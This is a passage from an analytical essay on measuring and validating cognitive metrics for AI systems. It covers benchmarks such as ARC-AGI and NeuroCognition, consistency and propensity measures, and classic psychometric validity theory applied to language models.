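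ARC-AGI-3 then gave developers a new measure of adapting to unfamiliar rules, and scores on it rose steeply within months. This fits the claim by Mineault and colleagues that progress follows measurement, but it also shows that a stall in one of these areas can end quickly without the brain recordings they want to use for training. To test their claim properly, researchers could take a set of neglected abilities, publish new benchmarks for a random half, and see whether models improved faster on that half.

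Mineault and colleagues offer further evidence from long tasks. If a model ran the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). This ratio has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. On Mineault and colleagues' curves, if a person and a model both succeed at one-hour tasks half the time, the person would succeed at ten-hour tasks about 21% of the time and the model about 3%.

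They attribute people's advantage to noticing and correcting mistakes. But the human figures pool people of different skill, and the most skilled would keep succeeding at long tasks even if nobody corrected any mistakes. On the same curves, the model does better than people on short tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time at 12-minute tasks, while people reach that rate only at tasks of about two and a half minutes. Even performance on long tasks therefore takes two numbers to describe, the typical task length and how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

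### Speed, cost and energy

Processing speed is a broad ability in CHC theory, but Hernández-Orallo says it is not really one. Burnell and colleagues also leave it out of their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to record speed for every faculty. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

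Cost can distinguish systems with similar accuracy. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for rules without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. They compare this with the top three scores of 2025, which were similar but cost over 5,000 times as much. Those systems were tested on private tasks, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible difference in difficulty would make the costs equal.

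Fulbright proposed dividing cognitive gain or work by energy as well as by time. Such a ratio can mislead on its own. A system that solves one puzzle for a penny has a better ratio than one that solves 90 for a dollar, but it leaves 89 of those puzzles unsolved. Testers would do better to report accuracy at several levels of spending. Hernández-Orallo would also count the data, computing and human labour used to build the system, which a price per task can leave out.

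These quantities meet both criteria: they are needed, and they can change separately from ability, since a faster chip can cut response time without changing any answers. They describe the conditions under which a system shows its abilities, so they should be reported alongside the ability scores rather than counted as abilities.

### Consistency

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail the next time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this problem, Humanity's First Exam (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It tests whether models answer 544 simple, everyday prompts correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Even a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering 100 such questions without a mistake.

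Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures cause. To measure consistency of results, they run each task several times, find the share of successes p, and average this quantity over the tasks:

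C = (2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first agent's consistency is 1, while the second's approaches 0 with enough repetitions. The first is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, despite large gains in accuracy. It rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The time and money an agent spent on the same task also varied a lot.

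Rabanser and colleagues call these dimensions independent of capability, but their formula limits how much consistency can vary at a given accuracy. An agent with 98% accuracy has a consistency of at least 0.92. The two metrics are most distinct when accuracy is middling. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 for consistency, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

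*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two metrics, recoverability and governability, for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world. An agent that deletes a file by mistake, for example, is less dangerous if it can restore the file.

### What a system tends to do

A system's behaviour depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. More ability normally helps, but someone can be too cautious or not cautious enough. In Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, such tendencies are called propensities, and each task has an ideal band for them. The chance of success is

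P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how sharply the chance of success falls outside the band, and A sets the highest chance to 1. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary curve for an ability.

Suppose a model is biased towards red things and has to choose the pot with more money. A slight bias is enough to make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but only a strong bias would make it choose the red pot if the blue one held $200. A test of counting would miss this bias, because the model can correctly identify which pot holds more.

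Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of models towards or away from four tendencies. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), narrows the source of that gain to the tendency to answer without enough knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the text provided.

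The follow-up offers tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the desire for power. Its quality check compared the band each question was written to have with the band a second language model assigned to it. The bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks the questions but does not yet measure any AI system. Some of the 28 propensities may also not be distinct from each other. Romero and colleagues list a need for achievement and a belief in the value of achievement separately because psychologists do, but say nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI.

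A model's tendencies can distort its ability scores. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, separate how well a model can tell whether it has enough evidence from how much evidence it requires before answering. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers whenever it is at least 50% sure and the other waits until it is 90% sure, the first will give more right answers and more wrong ones. A test that counts only right answers will rank the first model higher, while a test that penalises errors heavily will rank it lower. A family of metrics for cognition therefore needs to cover at least the tendencies that affect test scores, even if it leaves the others to safety research.

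### Where the system ends

Evaluators have to decide what counts as part of the system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests. This is like letting someone keep their scrap paper from one question to the next.

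Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to isolate the model. A score for the model alone also would not show how the product performs. They accept the awkward consequence that a person with a calculator would count as more intelligent than the same person without one.

Hernández-Orallo similarly thinks tests should allow tools such as spell checkers and phones, since people now use them to write and find their way. But a tool can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that questions about historical events no longer test a model's memory if it can search the internet.

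Suppose a person scores 60% on a set of word problems without a calculator and 95% with one, while a model scores 90% and 95%. The model leads by 30 points without a calculator, and the two tie when they have one. The scores without a calculator reflect skill at calculating, which is what a psychologist studying mental arithmetic needs to measure. An employer who provides calculators needs the other scores, which mostly reflect skill at working out what to calculate.

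Whichever boundary testers choose, they should keep it for the whole profile. Hernández-Orallo warns that when people say AI can do two things, they often mean that two different systems can do one each. A profile that took the best setup for each faculty would describe a system that nobody could use.

### Abilities that people lack

Lists of abilities drawn from human cognition can omit those that only other systems have. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of perceiving distance with laser pulses (LiDAR) and generating images directly, and expect AI systems to develop others. Their taxonomy, otherwise drawn from human cognition, includes text perception as a separate ability because language models receive text directly, while people take it in through sight or touch.

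Research on animals helps identify what the metrics should cover, and Hernández-Orallo drew partly on it for his list. But he left out smell, at which a dog would do very well, to keep the list short. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin argue that some AI behaviour has no biological precedent and will need entirely new constructs.

Researchers could look for abilities that their metrics miss in cases where a profile predicts performance badly. For example, two robots might have the same scores on all ten faculties, but one might move around a dark building much more easily. If the difference persisted on other tasks in the dark, it would justify a new metric. Tests made for people might never reveal the difference, because few of them take place in the dark.

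A percentile of the human population cannot measure an ability that no human has, because a system that barely manages the task and one that does it perfectly both outperform 100% of people. Hernández-Orallo recommends scales that do not depend on the population tested. For seeing in the dark, one could use the smallest obstacle that a system detects at ten metres, which would also be meaningful for a person or a bat.

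## How is a metric of cognition validated?

A test named after an ability may measure something else. Validating a metric means collecting evidence that its scores reflect the intended construct. Since the 1950s, psychologists have developed a series of checks for this, from defining the construct to changing it in an experiment.

AI researchers apply these checks unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. They found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about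 3.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 82% may be no better.

Most articles in the review had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Defining the construct and sampling it

A useful definition specifies what the construct excludes. For example, Bean and colleagues note that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), participants showed how far they agreed with statements about AI by where they stood in the room. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or on whether such systems have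 it.

Vague definitions lead to two errors that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is treating two abilities as one because they share a name, which would make a family of metrics too small. The jangle fallacy is treating one ability as two because it has two names, which would make the family too large.

The tasks then have to cover the definition. If reasoning includes continuing sequences, judging arguments and planning, a test of sequences alone leaves out most of it. Convenient sources of questions can also leave gaps. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use easy numbers, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions chosen at random from a defined range of tasks.

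A large set of questions can still measure an ability poorly. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used 19,535 questions, all of which required language. But 97% required it only at level 1 or 2 on a scale that goes up to 5, so the questions may not distinguish a good command of language from an excellent one. Researchers can check for this problem by simulating test-takers with known abilities and seeing whether the analysis recovers those abilities.

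### Reliability

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

Researchers can check a test's reliability on AI models by repeating it, rewording it or shuffling the answer options. A 2023 study by Coda-Forno and colleagues reworded an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled its answer options. The questionnaire's reliability was acceptable for only six of 12 models, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

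Newer models can answer a test very consistently without the test being valid. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), a statistical classifier was right about 81 to 83% of the time when identifying which model had answered a set of questionnaires. Each model's answers are therefore stable and distinctive, but they needn't measure the traits that the questionnaires are named after.

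Poor reliability can also make one ability look like two. If two tests measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.6, they will correlate at only about 0.6. A researcher who ignored the measurement error might conclude that the tests need separate metrics.

### Ruling out other ways of succeeding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that AI researchers should learn from people who study animals and babies. These researchers can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem, and they know how easily people imagine human thoughts behind behaviour. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, she gives six principles. Researchers should:

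- watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other minds and machines
- doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments to test alternatives
- vary the test items to see whether success carries over
- investigate how the system produces its answers
- separate competence from performance, because a task's other demands can hide an ability
- analyse errors and value negative results.

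The classic warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine because he could answer even when his trainer was away. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading people's expressions to know when to stop, so sending the trainer away had ruled out cues from the trainer but not from other questioners.

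Mitchell's other example is a 2007 experiment on whether babies prefer those who help others. Babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers ran several controls, including one to check that babies did not simply prefer upward movement.

In 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies preferred the hinderer instead. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each character about half the time. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that small changes in the new version might have obscured the circle's goal. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.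 That result counts heavily against the original finding, although it doesn't prove that bouncing was the explanation.

Mitchell's group applied the same approach to ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles. They asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When people drew the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overestimated their reasoning. It could also have underestimated their reasoning when the puzzles were images, because a model sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the grid's size and drew the wrong grid. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same checks.

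### Testing the internal structure

If a test measures one ability, its questions should mostly correlate with one another. If the definition divides the ability into parts, the questions should fall into groups that match those parts. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their subject as a composite, and they recommend measuring each part separately.

High correlations are good evidence only when the theory predicts them. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that established the idea of construct validity, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warn that high internal consistency may even lower validity. For example, ten versions of the same sum would correlate almost perfectly but cover very little of arithmetic.

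Watching people work through a test can show that it draws on more than one ability, which can't be seen from a total score. Cronbach and Meehl describe a US Navy aptitude test on relative movement that turned out to involve both mathematical reasoning and picturing movement in space.

### Agreement and separation

Scores on a test of reasoning should correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). But scores on two tests may also correlate because the tests have the same format. To separate the effect of format from the effect of the ability tested, Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

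Suppose researchers test reasoning and memory, each with both multiple-choice questions and interactive tasks. Scores on each test correlate at about 0.8 with scores on a repeat of it. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (interactive) | Construct | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Memory (multiple choice) and memory (interactive) | Construct | 0.62 | 0.19 |
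| Reasoning (multiple choice) and memory (multiple choice) | Format | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (interactive) and memory (interactive) | Format | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and memory (interactive) | Neither | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Memory (multiple choice) and reasoning (interactive) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Pattern A is evidence for two constructs. Tests of the same construct correlate substantially despite their different formats, and more strongly than tests that share only a format. The average correlation is 0.38 higher for pairs that share only a construct, and 0.15 higher for pairs that share only a format, than for pairs that share neither.

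In pattern B, sharing a format raises the average correlation by 0.58, while sharing a construct makes no difference. The two multiple-choice tests correlate with each other as highly as each does with a repeat of itself, so their scores can't be used to distinguish reasoning from memory. A researcher who had used only multiple-choice questions would have seen the correlation of 0.80 and might have claimed to have found a single general ability. Correlations of about 0.8 in all six rows would be real evidence for one ability.

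Campbell and Fiske also require the constructs to relate to one another in the same way under every method. This check needs at least three constructs, because two have only one relationship to compare.

Their review of published data found many failures. In a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, three parts of a social intelligence test (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental test that used a similar kind of task. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. For Google DeepMind's faculty of social cognition to count as separate, its measures would have to correlate more strongly with one another than with measures of other abilities that use similar tasks.

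Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). But existing benchmarks do not combine every concept with every format, so the two effects are hard to separate fully.

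Desai and colleagues also found that reasoning benchmarks were not clearly distinct from knowledge benchmarks. Estimating two abilities instead of one improved predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so they were no more alike than the mixed pair. Two knowledge benchmarks were more alike, with an improvement of 0.002. The method can detect a real separation, since the improvement was 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in scale could have hidden a smaller distinction between reasoning and knowledge.

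Some tests may not measure what their names suggest. For instance, in BBQ, a bias benchmark, a model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

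### Prediction and intervention

Next, researchers test whether the score predicts something outside the test, such as success at work. This outside measure, called a criterion, can be less accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

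The criterion should also be independent of the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. It treated human ratings as the main criterion because AI judges might share biases with the models they were rating.

A metric can correlate with a criterion because a third factor, such as model size, affects both, so an intervention provides stronger evidence. If researchers improve a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should rise, and its memory score should rise less or not at all. A score can also rise without the ability improving. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of the ability behind schoolwork. Similarly, if training on thousands of grid puzzles raises a model's puzzle score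 but doesn't help it solve unfamiliar problems, the score reflects practice.

Cronbach and Meehl also cite a study in which brain surgery disrupted patients' performance on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. The researcher, Porteus, took this as evidence that the maze test was the better measure of planning. The argument works only if evidence other than the maze test shows that the surgery harmed planning. Otherwise, the patients might simply have become worse at mazes.

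### Three views of validity

Researchers can do all these checks and still disagree about whether a test is valid. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to behaviour. For example, a theory might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Scores that follow this pattern support interpreting the test as a measure of reasoning.

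On this view validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% can be due to it. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that involves creativity, a tentative minimum for that share is 36% (0.60 squared).

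Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from tests to how people interpret and use the scores. Each use needs its own supporting argument, which for Messick included the consequences of using the scores. For example, there could be good evidence for using a test to guide tutors but none for using it to choose employees.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes. A composite index has trouble meeting these two conditions, although it could still be useful for predictions.

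A hypothetical puzzle test for AI models produces scores that relate to scores on memory tests and other reasoning tests as theory predicts. Companies that use it to choose a model for checking contracts get fewer errors, but nobody knows what inside the models produces the scores. Cronbach and Meehl would provisionally accept the test as a measure of reasoning. Messick and Kane would accept it for choosing a contract checker, but would want a new argument before anyone used it to choose a model for medical advice. Borsboom and colleagues would say that nobody had yet shown the test to be valid.

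Suppose instead that engineers find a mechanism for reasoning inside the models, and that strengthening or weakening it changes the score as expected, but the scores don't correlate with other tests as predicted or predict how well models check contracts. Borsboom and colleagues could call the test valid. Cronbach and Meehl would have to revise the test or the theory, and Messick and Kane would see no case for using the test to choose a contract checker.

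Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Research on how models work internally has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, so Borsboom's conditions are hard to meet for an ability as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben proposes starting with CHC theory, building tests of narrow tasks, combining the results into ability scores, and checking whether those scores relate to one another as the theory predicts.

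If test results don't fit the theory, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is sensible for a new benchmark, but it could lead researchers to keep a theory of human abilities despite evidence that models are organised differently. For example, when Ilić and Gignac failed to find four CHC abilities in language models, the problem could have been the tests or the theory.

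Psychology has not fully solved these problems either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI researchers who borrow a well-known human test may therefore be using one that has not been properly validated even for people.

### When the test-takers are a few related models

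Many of these checks rely on correlations across many independent test-takers. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.75. If the 25 models come from eight families of near-copies, the interval is closer to −0.32 to 0.89. Running each model a thousand times would measure its score more precisely but would not add test-takers.

One remedy is to treat families of models, rather than single models, as the units of analysis. To estimate their uncertainty, Desai and colleagues repeatedly drew whole families at random from the 31 in their sample. They also got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. These methods give a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but they don't make the sample larger.

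Another approach uses many varied tasks instead of many test-takers. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) objects that in ordinary item response theory, a system's estimated ability can change when researchers add other systems to the sample. It proposes estimating one system's abilities from how its success changes with the demands of each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* similarly plots a model's success against the level of a demand, such as knowledge of natural science. It defines the model's ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so other models' results do not affect the estimate.

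The method works only if the ratings of demand are sound and the demands vary independently. If the questions that need the most scientific knowledge also need the most reasoning, a model's failures on them could come from a lack of either. A good set of questions would include some that need a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, and others that need the reverse.

Researchers could also help validate metrics by training copies of one model on different skills, the same experiment that could test Burnham's deep and contingent explanations. They would train one copy to reason better and another to remember better. If each copy improved mainly on the metric for its trained skill, across several test formats, this would be good evidence that the two metrics measure different abilities in that model. Repeating the experiment with models from independent developers would show whether the result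 holds more widely.

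## How would four candidate metrics be tested?

A family of metrics would probably cover fluid reasoning, working memory, metacognition and learning from experience. Psychologists have standard tests of each ability in people, and researchers have recently given similar tests to language models. The results show how a system can score high or low for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

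*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three clinical tests of reasoning, working memory and cognitive flexibility into a benchmark called NeuroCognition. The paper tests ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven people took the memory and flexibility tests, and nine took a text version of the reasoning test.

Haznitrama and colleagues wanted more basic tasks because ordinary benchmarks overlap so much. When they analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it between 0.77 and 0.94. Yet models with high scores still failed at tasks that people find trivial. The researchers hoped simpler tests of separate abilities would show why.

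Across the ten models, the combined NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, about as high as the benchmarks' own loadings. The combined score therefore looks like another measure of general capability, and the claim that NeuroCognition measures something new depends on its separate tests.

### Fluid reasoning

Raven's Progressive Matrices is the standard human test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker works out how the figures change along the rows and columns, then chooses the missing one from eight options. The score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 12.5% on average.

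NeuroCognition has 140 picture puzzles of this kind and 200 text puzzles, in which strings of characters replace the figures. In one row, for example, the strings might have three, five and seven characters. People got only 43% of the text puzzles right, while those who did the picture puzzles in an earlier study got 81%. Models did better on the text puzzles. GPT-5 got 54% of them right but only about 28% of the picture puzzles. The best model on the picture puzzles, Qwen3-VL-235B, got about 49% of those right.

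Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning, by definition, does not depend on format. But a definition can't establish this, so it needs a validation study. The two versions also use different rules, which could contribute to the gap between them. A cleaner control would present the same puzzle in both formats, as the algebra test with balanced scales did. If both formats measure the same ability, people who do well in one should also do well in the other.

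Test-takers could also score well on the text puzzles just by comparing the options, because each wrong option is an altered copy of the right answer. If the answer is ACEG, the wrong options might include CAEG, 1CEG and ACEGK. Someone who never saw the grid could choose ACEG because it has the most in common with the rest. Asking test-takers to write the missing string themselves removes this shortcut. Under that condition, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 39% and Grok 4 Fast's from 69% to 56%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 61%. Showing models the options without the grid would test more directly how much the shortcut helps.

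Another reason to doubt the multiple-choice version is that four models scored higher on it with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Haznitrama and colleagues think that the wrong options confuse models that reason at length. The same thing would happen if comparing the options worked better than working out the rules. Under either explanation, the test needs more checks before anyone relies on it to measure reasoning.

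Scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of unfamiliar problems than with scores on tests of knowledge. The picture puzzle scores fit this pattern, correlating at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 and 0.09 with the average of the ordinary benchmarks. But only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the others on ARC-AGI-2, that correlation falls to about 0.65. If a larger sample showed that the scores correlated more with image recognition than with other reasoning tests, the picture puzzles would not be a valid measure of models' reasoning.

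### Working memory

In the working memory test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, a computer hides a token in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the game continues until it has been in every box. Players make an error if they reopen a box they have just found empty, or open one that can no longer contain a token. The score is

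S = (tokens found / total tokens) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 20 errors in 100 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

As with digit span, a model can reread the earlier moves in its prompt instead of remembering them. To see how much this matters, the researchers also showed people the full history of moves. People's average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981, closing about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Participants also blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened.

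With the history in view, the test loses most of what makes it a memory test for people. Haznitrama and colleagues accept this but say it still measures manipulation, which means selecting, updating and acting on information. The best models were almost perfect on the text version, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.000 even with 12 boxes and two kinds of token.

The models scored lower when the boxes appeared only in pictures. In the harder picture version, GPT-5 scored 0.631 and six of the ten models scored below 0.03. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they have. But the weaker models' errors suggest a simpler explanation, that they could not tell where the boxes were. On average, 98 of o4-Mini's 144 guesses named a box that did not exist. Adding a text description of the same position raised GPT-5's score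 to 0.989. Low scores on the pictures are therefore poor evidence of weak working memory.

A better test for models would leave everything in the prompt but make old information interfere with new. *Unable to Forget* (2025) did this with values that kept changing, and its main results appear in *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to track two items, but less than 5% of the time with 46. The text was the same length in both cases, so length can't explain the drop. Accuracy was higher in larger models, but not in models that could take in longer texts.

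Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked for the cause inside 15 models as they did the N-back task, one version of which is Hou and colleagues' letter-matching task. When a model missed a match, the components that carried out the task were usually attending to the right item, but competing items interfered with the answer. Removing the interference helped, especially in larger models. Borsboom and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, which concerns how the scores arise. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the leading models might work differently.

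A good metric of working memory should correlate with other tests that involve interference and should not simply reflect how much text a model can take in. In NeuroCognition, the harder text version of the box test correlated at 0.43 with a test of answering questions about long passages. With only ten models, the true correlation could be from about −0.3 to 0.8. The metric would fail if adding irrelevant text lowered scores as much as adding items to track did.

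### Switching between known rules

NeuroCognition tests flexibility with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Players match cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and are told only whether each match is right, so they have to work out which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Each completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so a rule that took seven guesses earns 0.71.

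People averaged 0.78, and GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the easier text version. These scores are about as high as a perfect player could expect. Suppose each guess tests one of three possible rules. Even a perfect player discovers each change by making an error and then has two rules left to try, so the expected score over six rules is about 0.79. Anything higher is partly luck, so the text version can't show which of the best models is most flexible.

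Models may also do well because they have read about this famous test. The prompt named it and listed the features that might matter. A fairer version would use new materials and let players discover which features matter. Scores should then correlate with those on other tests of switching, but the correlation between NeuroCognition's harder text version and one such test was only 0.24.

The errors are more informative than the total. In the harder picture version, Qwen3-VL-235B chose a rule that feedback had already eliminated 79% of the times it could have done so. The figure was still 51% in the harder text version, where the cards appeared as text, so misread pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

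### Learning from experience

The card test requires players to choose among a few familiar rules. Learning from experience is the broader ability to do better at an unfamiliar task because of earlier attempts. In a common experiment, people have to discover an unknown logical rule from examples, and researchers plot accuracy against the number of examples seen to get a learning curve. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) applied this experiment to language models.

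Wang distinguishes the height of a skill curve from its slope. A final score measures only the height, so it cannot measure learning. If two systems play the same game five times, they could finish with the same score even if one improved over the five games and the other did not.

| System | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
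| B | 20 | 35 | 50 | 62 | 72 |

System A has the higher final score, but it improved by only 2 points per attempt, while B improved by about 13. A may have already known similar games. It may also have learned very quickly during the first attempt, in which case the slope would understate its learning. New rules reduce the advantage of prior knowledge, and recording progress within the first attempt would show fast learning.

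For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Eleven models played each game five or ten times in a row, and the researchers repeated the series three times. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. In the table, the gain is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few. The human rows use only the students with the highest peak scores in each game.

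| Player | Peak score | Gain | Slope per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 17.1 | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved more. With only three series of attempts, the difference in their gains is small enough that their ranking by improvement could easily change.

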